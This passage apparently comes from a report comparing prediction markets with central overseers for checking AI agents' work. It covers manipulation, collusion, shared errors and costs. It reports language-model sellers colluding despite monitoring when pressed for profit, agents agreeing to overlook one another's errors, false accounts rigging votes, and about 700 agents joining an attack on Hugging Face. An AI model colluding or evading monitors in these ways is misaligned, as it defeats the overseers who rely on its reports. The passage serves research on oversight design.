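In the simulations, the whale put the probability at 0.6 when the truth was expected to be 0.5, and it needed about 40% of the money to distort the price noticeably. Smart and colleagues conclude that markets are fairly resilient. But the 40% threshold depends on the whale exaggerating modestly, which by the formula produces an error of 4 points. A manipulator who traded as though the answer were certain to be yes would, by the same formula, produce that error with 8% of the money. In a market of five agents with equal budgets, one such agent would shift the price by 10 points.

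The distortion was temporary in the full simulation, and well-informed bettors profited from it. The other bettors recovered well because each received fresh private information in every period, which most of Manifold's traders probably did not. They recovered more slowly when they were reluctant to update their beliefs. Copying the price moderately made little difference, but when bettors relied on the price alone, it recovered more slowly and began to swing up and down.

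Smart and colleagues suggest limits on trades or budgets. An operator that issues credits to its agents can easily impose these limits, but identifying a manipulator from its trades is harder because honest, informed traders also move prices. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) estimates how far trades move prices on that site, but for this reason it does not infer intent from a price movement.

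### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader that only distorts the market price loses money when the true answer arrives, but one that can change the outcome avoids this loss. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports signs of this in a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. The settlement price came from a data service that averages prices from several exchanges. A trader could buy the contract and then buy enough Bitcoin just before the deadline to raise the settlement price.

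After the contract's launch in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The rise was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even. Prices partly reversed within ten seconds of the deadline, whereas orders based on real news should have had a lasting effect.

Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with unusually heavy late trading as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time in manipulated periods when the late orders went against it. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest. They selected these accounts by their profits, which do not prove intent to manipulate.

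In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price for the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared after the change. The accounts classed as manipulators in the 79 days before it made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. A group chosen for past profits would probably have earned less anyway, but late orders also stopped overturning likely results.

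An overseer can use the same remedy by settling a bet about Agent C's reliability on its error rate over a month of filings, instead of on one filing that another agent might alter. Adding informed traders would not solve this problem, because a trader that correctly forecasts the honest outcome still loses if someone changes it.

### Sellers that can talk to one another

A checking agent is rewarded for exposing errors, but it may earn more if the agents agree to overlook one another's errors. Such an agreement is a cartel, in which competitors compete less to share a larger profit. Most experiments on collusion among AI agents involve sellers setting prices, so they apply only indirectly to agents that check one another's work.

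Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, placed five sellers and five buyers, all language models, in a simulated metals market. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In most conditions, the sellers could message one another, but the prompts did not suggest collusion. In some sessions, sellers learned that a monitor was reading their messages and that they would lose their licences if they colluded. In others, the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut them down if their profit margins were too low.

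| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages tried harder to coordinate and asked for higher prices. Their total profit was lower, although the margins of error overlap, and this was probably because buyers refused more of their offers. Monitoring lowered prices when the sellers were under no pressure, but made almost no difference when the chief executive demanded profits. An overseer that penalises collusion could therefore fail to prevent it if the agents' owners reward the results of collusion.

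### More agents and more varied agents

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied sellers that could not send messages and could coordinate only through prices. The sellers used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Patient sellers aimed to maximise long-term profit, while myopic ones aimed to maximise only current profit. Some sellers faced a Q-learner, a simple program that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation.

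| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the Q-learner kept learning |
| One large model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

A cartel of patient sellers can last because each would lose future profits if it started a price war. A myopic seller ignores those losses, and a seller that cannot see past prices may not notice that a rival has cheated. Combining models of different sizes did not undermine collusion in this way, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion also did not weaken steadily as sellers joined, since prices were higher with three sellers than with two.

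Keppo and colleagues found almost no collusion among five sellers, but the five sellers in the metals market kept trying to coordinate. Communication probably explains most of the difference. When Agrawal and colleagues removed the messages, asking prices did not stay above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. They also found that groups mixing GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned slightly more than groups using either model alone, though again the margins of error overlap. The experiments suggest that an operator should give its agents different goals or information and restrict private messages, rather than rely only on models from different companies.

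Large groups can still collude. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding a way to communicate. Unlike the sellers in these experiments, they were not competing for the same customers, so they had less to gain by defecting.

### High prices that nobody enforces

Agents can produce cartel-like results without colluding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that a cartel also needs enforcement, with members punishing anyone who cheats. They test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cheat in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test makes one charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then drops its price to 1.63 there but stays at 1.81 in the original, the forced cut caused the rival's response.

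They applied this test to a trading market closer to a prediction market. Two traders know an asset's value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined total of their orders and some random orders. The more the two traders buy or sell, the more the price reveals about the asset's value. In the competitive equilibrium, each orders 0.71 units for every unit of difference in value. If they form a cartel, each orders 0.53 units and earns an eighth more. On these figures, the cartel reduces the share of the variation in value that the price reflects from 67% to 53%.

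Dou and co-authors (2025) reported collusion among trading algorithms trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Tran and Yu similarly trained Q-learners, a type of reinforcement learning program, and found that their trading fell 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one Q-learner was forced to trade more, its rival did not respond, and the extra trading was profitable. Random orders had made some large trades look bad, and the Q-learners had stopped trying them, an error that Dou and co-authors had also identified. A Q-learner trained to count only immediate rewards, which future punishment could not deter, traded even less.

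In a pricing game, by contrast, Q-learners punished price cuts. After one cut its price, its rival cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the one that cut first lost money. Of nine language models that were prompted without further training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and its prices resembled a cartel's in just two of eight sessions. In the trading game, GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level.

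Training can accidentally teach a small language model to enforce high prices. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that sometimes cut its price, and the model learned to match the cuts. When two copies played each other, they kept prices high because neither could gain by undercutting the other. This happened in only four of nine training runs. Copies trained against a rival that always matched their last price earned the same profits but did not punish undercutting.

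Keppo and colleagues measured only prices, and argue that high prices hurt customers whatever causes them. Measuring only prices is reasonable for detecting harm, but an operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A new competitor may break up a cartel, whereas agents that hold back out of habit may need retraining. The poor prices are equally uninformative to an overseer in both cases.

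### Published rules and penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties prevent collusion better than instructions do. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms run by language models could sell several products, and could collude by dividing the products between them so that each had little competition.

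The study compared three arrangements in 90 runs each, covering six pairs of models. The firms had either no rules against collusion, a written ban in their prompts, or a published set of rules. The published rules listed the conditions a firm could be in, the evidence that would move it between them, the penalties, and how a firm could recover from a penalty. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market's public results, and another imposed only the penalties that the rules allowed. The system kept a permanent record of its decisions and did not directly alter the firms' choices.

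Published rules and penalties lowered the average severity of collusion from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale, a fall of 1.28 standard deviations. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to 5 (5.6%). A written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

The experiment is good evidence that a ban needs consequences. It does not show which parts of the system are necessary, because the firms faced the public rules, monitoring and penalties together. The researchers measured collusion from the market's structure, and the monitor relied on public market results, so some of the improvement could come from firms learning to avoid visible signs of collusion. The system also keeps a central overseer, as does the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

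### Nine judges or nine copies

Penalties for collusion don't prevent agents from making the same mistake without colluding. Suppose nine judges vote on whether the revenue figure is right, and each judge is correct 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is correct 90% of the time, but if the judges are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

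Real models fall between these extremes. In Kota's test of AI judges, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. One rough way to extend this to nine judges is to assume that they all give the same answer on some questions and err independently on the rest. The share of questions with a common answer then equals the correlation. The last column is for agents that average numerical estimates instead of voting. It uses the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

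| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of nine judges' majority | Independent estimates that nine are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 0.53 | 79% | 1.7 |
| 0.69 | 76% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 |

Adding more agents can never make their average more accurate than 1/*r* independent estimates would be, where *r* is the correlation between the agents' errors. At a correlation of 0.53, the limit is 1.9 independent estimates. Other patterns of shared error would give different voting results. None of Kota's models was among the best of 2026. Because Kota's judges shared their sources, giving each agent different evidence may reduce shared errors more than adding another model would.

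Prediction markets are also vulnerable to shared errors. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed with bettors' attitudes to risk or the spread of their budgets, but it fell when all the bettors had the same bias. Agents that make the same mistake affect the price as much as a single trader with their combined budget would. Suppose twenty agents have equal budgets. Nineteen are copies that misread the units and put the probability that the revenue figure is right at 0.95, while the other reads the filing correctly and puts it at 0.05. If the price is the average of their beliefs, it will be 0.905. An overseer that checks only figures priced below 0.9 would accept the error, although one agent had found it.

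### One operator under many names

Some agents that look independent may belong to one operator, which can make a vote that counts each account equally much less accurate. Suppose the nine independent judges above are honest, and someone adds four accounts that always vote for the wrong answer. At least seven of the nine honest judges must now be right for the majority to be right, so the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 46%.

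Market prices are harder to manipulate with multiple accounts because they depend on money. Under Hanson's rule, moving a price costs the same whether one account makes the whole trade or twenty accounts split it. In the formula for a whale's influence, what matters is also its share of the money, not its number of accounts. But a whale can avoid a limit on how much each account can trade by opening more accounts, and the market's operator would lose money if it gave every new account free credits.

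False names are also useful where agents' rewards depend on one another's reports. In peer prediction, two accounts with the same owner can agree on what to report without reading the program. In debate, an owner that controls both sides can have one of them lose on purpose. Requiring deposits would make false names more expensive, and verifying accounts' legal owners would make them easier to spot, but a public trading record alone does not reveal them. Dai and colleagues could follow every account's profits on a blockchain but could not tell from that record how many people were behind the 821 accounts.

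### Bubbles among language-model traders

Agents can also drive a price far from the truth without a manipulator, a cartel or false names. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which human traders had produced price bubbles, and replaced the people with language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3/0.05 = 60. The agents knew both figures, but not the formula for the market price:

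price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

High forecasts raise the price, which makes those forecasts more accurate. Suppose that in every period five agents forecast a price of 80 and one forecasts 60, the asset's correct value. The price is then 75.9. The experiment's payment rule rewards accurate forecasts, so the five earn 848 points each and the agent that forecast 60 earns nothing. An agent that knows what the asset is worth can therefore earn more by basing its forecast on what it expects the others to think.

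Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, from small open ones to o3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They defined a bubble as a price above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three consecutive periods. When all six agents used the same model, some of the most advanced models settled on the correct value, while others produced bubbles much like those of human traders. Some weaker models avoided bubbles without using the reasoning that economic theory assumes.

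Mixed groups were less predictable. The same group could settle near the correct value in one run and produce repeated bubbles in another, and a bubble could form even if only a minority of the group used models that produced bubbles in unmixed groups. Advanced models that had valued the asset correctly in unmixed groups began to follow trends when other agents did. This could raise their profits at the expense of weaker models, but it also made prices more volatile. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, appeared to reason about what the other agents would do, and it earned more while making the market less stable.

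Mixing different models should reduce shared errors, but it can also make prices less stable. This danger is smaller in an ordinary prediction market, because a contract never pays more than £1 and eventually settles on an outcome that the traders' forecasts do not determine. It is greater if traders expect to sell long before the contract settles, or if contracts settle on the market's own final forecast. An overseer should also be careful about keeping only the most profitable traders, since some may have profited by following a bubble rather than by knowing the answer.

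## Markets and central overseers compared on accuracy, cost and scale

Manipulation, collusion and shared errors weaken markets, but a central overseer also makes mistakes and can pass them on to every agent it directs. Few experiments compare the two directly. In those that do, WALLA's wagers came within about three percentage points of central weighting, and a decision market in the Massey simulation did about as well as a central learner. Larger experiments compare central coordination with other ways of organising agents, but they don't involve bets or payments.

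### Teams with and without a coordinator

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks, tools and total computing budget to single agents and to small teams, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their answers. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages and settle on an answer together. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the work and reviews the results. The table shows the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed.

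| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (junior analyst's work) | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In PlanCraft, each step changes the materials available for the next, so the work is hard to divide, and splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent less for reasoning. On a sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34% to 28%. That set and SWE-bench had only 20 tasks each, so their results could be off by as much as 20 points.

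Across the first four sets, centralised teams completed 46.3% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took 27.7 turns on average and the single agents 7.2. The best-supported finding is that a team adds least where one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The stronger models of 2026 probably exceed that rate on more tasks than the models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents under an orchestrator.

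In the study, removing the orchestrator changed accuracy much less than removing all communication did. The decentralised teams were discussion groups, so the study cannot show whether a market would beat an orchestrator.

### The 17.2 and 4.4 figures

According to the abstract of the study's first version, which is the source of its best-known figures, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These cannot be ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on the original four sets, so no team could fail even twice as often. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often.

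The revised version covers 260 configurations instead of 180, and its abstract no longer includes either number. Both remain in the body as "trace-level" figures, calculated from the text of the agents' recorded steps. For whole tasks, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between teams, the trace-level figure did not predict success. They also report that teams whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 4.4.

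The breakdown by type of error is more useful to an overseer. The rate of rounding and unit-conversion mistakes, like Agent C's, was 21–24% for single agents and 18.3% for both centralised and decentralised teams, so an orchestrator was no better than peers at catching them. An orchestrator was better at keeping track of the whole job, as failures to use facts established earlier fell from 16–25% to 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with peers.

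### Errors that start at the centre

An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistakes, but it also passes its own on to every worker. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular systems for running teams of agents, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the systems every agent eventually did, even in some where one agent was assigned to review the work.

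Two of the systems had a central agent that exchanged messages with workers. In both, the false notice reached 100% of the agents when it started with the central agent, but when it started with a worker it reached 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

This probably explains how both studies can be right. If Agent C misreads the table, its figure goes through Agent A, which may notice the error. But if Agent A wrongly tells the others that all figures are in millions, no other agent checks the statement before they receive it. The studies also measured different things, and an agent can adopt a false statement and still complete its task.

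Replacing the central agent with a network of peers does not solve the problem. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their data, each exposure to a false claim has a probability *β* of convincing an agent. An agent that hears the claim from *k* others adopts it with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

They estimated *β* at 0.37 for a fully connected group, so an agent that hears the claim from three others adopts it 75% of the time. Systems in which every agent could read every message were almost completely contaminated within three steps. A market price can have the same effect as a central agent if every trader treats it as information, as some bettors did in the simulations by Smart and colleagues.

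### Free negotiation and central matching

Agents also have to divide up work, either by bargaining or through a central procedure. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared the two in markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. All the agents in a market used either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. Either a program paired them at random or the job seekers chose their partners. In the central version, each job seeker submitted one ranking of the companies and a program made the matches.

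One such program uses deferred acceptance. Every job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until the applications stop. If the rankings are honest, the result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their matches. A job seeker cannot do better by submitting a false ranking.

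Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Negotiation with assigned partners never did so in more than 60%. When job seekers chose whom to approach, the rate was usually below 70%, but it reached 99% or 100% in three settings. Negotiation also takes more messages. Deferred acceptance needs only five rankings, while negotiation with assigned partners can take 300 messages.

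In comparable markets, 95% of the agents' rankings under deferred acceptance were truthful, against about 55% in an experiment with people. But theory did not always predict when the agents would be truthful. Under top trading cycles, another procedure that gives no advantage to lying, Gemini's agents were truthful at rates mostly between 70% and 90%. They were truthful more often under a procedure in which lying can be advantageous. Operators should therefore test a mechanism on their own agents, even if it has been proved incentive-compatible.

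The agents in this study knew one another's preferences, and their task had no factual answer. The results support using a central program for jobs such as assigning critics to reports, but provide little evidence about who should judge the reports. Deferred acceptance is itself a mechanism from economics, and it worked because a central coordinator collected the rankings and applied the rules.

### What 10,000 questions a day would cost

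An operator that uses Hanson's market maker to check 10,000 yes/no claims a day, with *b* = 100 and an opening price of 0.5, can lose up to 69.3 units on each claim, or about 693,000 units a day. If the units are play credits, or if the operator owns all the traders, no money leaves the company. If the traders belong to other firms and want to be paid in money, the operator can limit its losses by reducing *b*, but that also reduces what traders earn for being right.

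This limits how much a market can save. Suppose it costs £1 of computing to find out whether a claim is true. A trader that does so can expect to earn *b* ln 2 by moving the price from 0.5, so *b* must be at least £1.44. At that value the operator pays out £1 per claim, or £10,000 a day, which is what it would cost to check every claim directly. If the market instead opens at 0.98 and 98% of such claims are true, an informed trader expects to earn only 0.098*b*. The operator must raise *b* to £10.20, and its expected loss is still £1 per claim. A market therefore saves money only if the traders already know something useful from their other work.

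The table gives the minimum number of calls to a model under several procedures, based on the experiments described earlier.

| Procedure | Calls per claim | Calls for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor reads each log | 1 | 10,000 |
| A critic objects and a judge decides | 2 | 20,000 |
| WALLA with four models | 4 | 40,000 |
| Galanis's market with three traders | 3–9 | 30,000–90,000 |
| Market making as Gho and colleagues ran it | 5–19 | 50,000–190,000 |

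The length of each call matters as much as the number of calls. If every log has 50,000 tokens, the monitor reads 500 million tokens a day. Three traders would read 1.5 billion if each read every log in full, but only 60 million if they already knew the relevant facts and needed just 2,000 tokens each to trade once. A monitor uses fewer tokens when traders would have to read the whole log, and a market can use fewer when the relevant knowledge is already spread among the traders. Very long logs make central reading expensive. The METR and Redwood investigators spent roughly $300 in computing credits on each transcript from the Hugging Face incident.

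Separate markets can give linked claims inconsistent prices. If Agent C's revenue figure is wrong, Agent D's trend is probably wrong too, but two separate markets could price the figure at 0.2 and the trend at 0.9. A joint market avoids such contradictions by pricing every combination of answers. With *n* yes/no claims there are 2^*n* combinations, which is 1,024 for ten claims and over a billion for thirty. The maximum subsidy grows only in proportion to *n*, because *b* ln 2^*n* equals *nb* ln 2, but the computation grows exponentially because Hanson's formula adds up a term for every combination. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* shows that exact pricing is computationally hard even when the rules tightly restrict what traders can bet on. An operator would have to approximate the prices or keep the linked groups small.

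Running many markets also leaves fewer traders for each one. If each of 10,000 daily claims needed three traders, twenty agents would each have to trade in 1,500 markets a day. If no informed agent trades in a market, its price is just the operator's opening guess. An overseer should check the number of trades before relying on a price.

Agents may act on a claim while its market is still open. Traders must trade one after another to learn from each other, whereas a monitor can read thousands of logs at once. Delay makes errors harder to undo. When Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at the second message, agents had built about one round of work on it, and by the sixth message they had built 3.9 rounds.

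### One strong forecaster instead of a market

If one AI system can forecast as well as the best people, an operator might simply ask it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and put the probability at 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5% to 10%.

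Tournaments are better evidence than one unresolved question. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. Luck matters a lot in such a contest, and one Preseen system had fallen to fortieth partway through the summer cup. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems were too close to rank, with the systems perhaps slightly ahead in finance and slightly behind elsewhere. The systems were improving quickly, so this comparison may already be out of date.

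The founder of one AI forecasting company said that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If that is true, the system's forecasts were more accurate than the market price thousands of times. But he also said that it could not do this again, because it had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing with it. The system made its profits through trades that corrected the market's prices, so an operator who read those prices afterwards got much of the benefit without hiring the company.

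A forecaster can replace a market only if it has the information the traders have. These systems mostly research public events. To judge Agent C's figure, a forecaster would need the filing and the log, and it could not get them if another firm held them and refused to share. Relying on one model also leaves nobody to correct its errors. These systems have little track record on long-term or unusual questions, and the blog's author did not accept their estimates of a 1% and 2.2% chance of a treaty that he hopes to see.

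At $8 each, 10,000 forecasts a day would cost $80,000, although checking a single log should take much less research. An operator can also combine the two methods by opening each market at the forecaster's probability. If the forecaster says 0.95 and is right about such claims 95% of the time, the average cost with *b* = 100 falls from 69.3 to 19.9. The worst-case cost, incurred when the claim turns out to be false, rises to 300.

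### The centre that every market keeps

A market does only some of an overseer's work. Someone must still decide which 10,000 questions to ask. If nobody opens a market on the units in Agent C's table, no trader earns anything by noticing them. Agents could propose questions, but someone would still have to decide which ones to subsidise. The operator also sets the traders' budgets, the closing time and *b*, all of which affect the price. Someone must then settle the bets, whether Kalshi's staff, UMA's voters or the AI judge in an evidence market. The four-layer proposal by Tomašev and colleagues also keeps a central overseer.

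A market operator mostly sets general rules and settles disputes, whereas a central monitor judges each piece of work. Outsiders can inspect the rules in advance, and the operator can apply them to more agents without rewriting them. But writing clear questions and settling disputes takes more effort as the number of questions grows.

### Mechanisms that direct the overseer

An overseer can use a mechanism to choose what to examine and still make the final decision. Xie and colleagues tested such a system, though it involves no bets. Their program intercepts every message between agents, splits it into claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns to the sender any that contradict it.

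The operator chooses how to treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. On the strict setting, the program checks all of them against outside evidence. On the balanced setting, it checks only those from influential agents, such as the one that writes the summary, and passes on the others with a warning. In the financial workflow, it would pass on Agent C's figure with a warning and fully check Agent A's summary. On every setting, the program kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The program is also a new central point of failure, because an error that enters its record of confirmed claims will look trustworthy to every agent.

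An overseer could use a market to choose which claims to check, based on how much traders doubt them instead of who sent them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims are false and the overseer can check 1,200. If it picks them at random, it will find about 60 false claims. Now suppose 1,000 claims have prices below 0.9 and 300 of those are false. If the overseer checks all 1,000 and a random 200 of the other 9,000, it will find about 304 false claims.

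The random checks find only about four of these, but they show that roughly 2% of the claims with high prices are false, which the operator could not establish from prices alone. The operator also uses the results to pay the traders, and multiplies those payments by 45 to make up for the claims it leaves unchecked.

An agent that profits from a false claim still has a reason to push the claim's price above 0.9, where the chance of a check is only 1 in 45. If the claim is worth £100 to the agent, the penalty for a false claim would have to exceed £4,500 to deter it. The overseer could use a smaller penalty if it checked high-priced claims more often, and could reserve those extra checks for the claims that would do the most harm if false.
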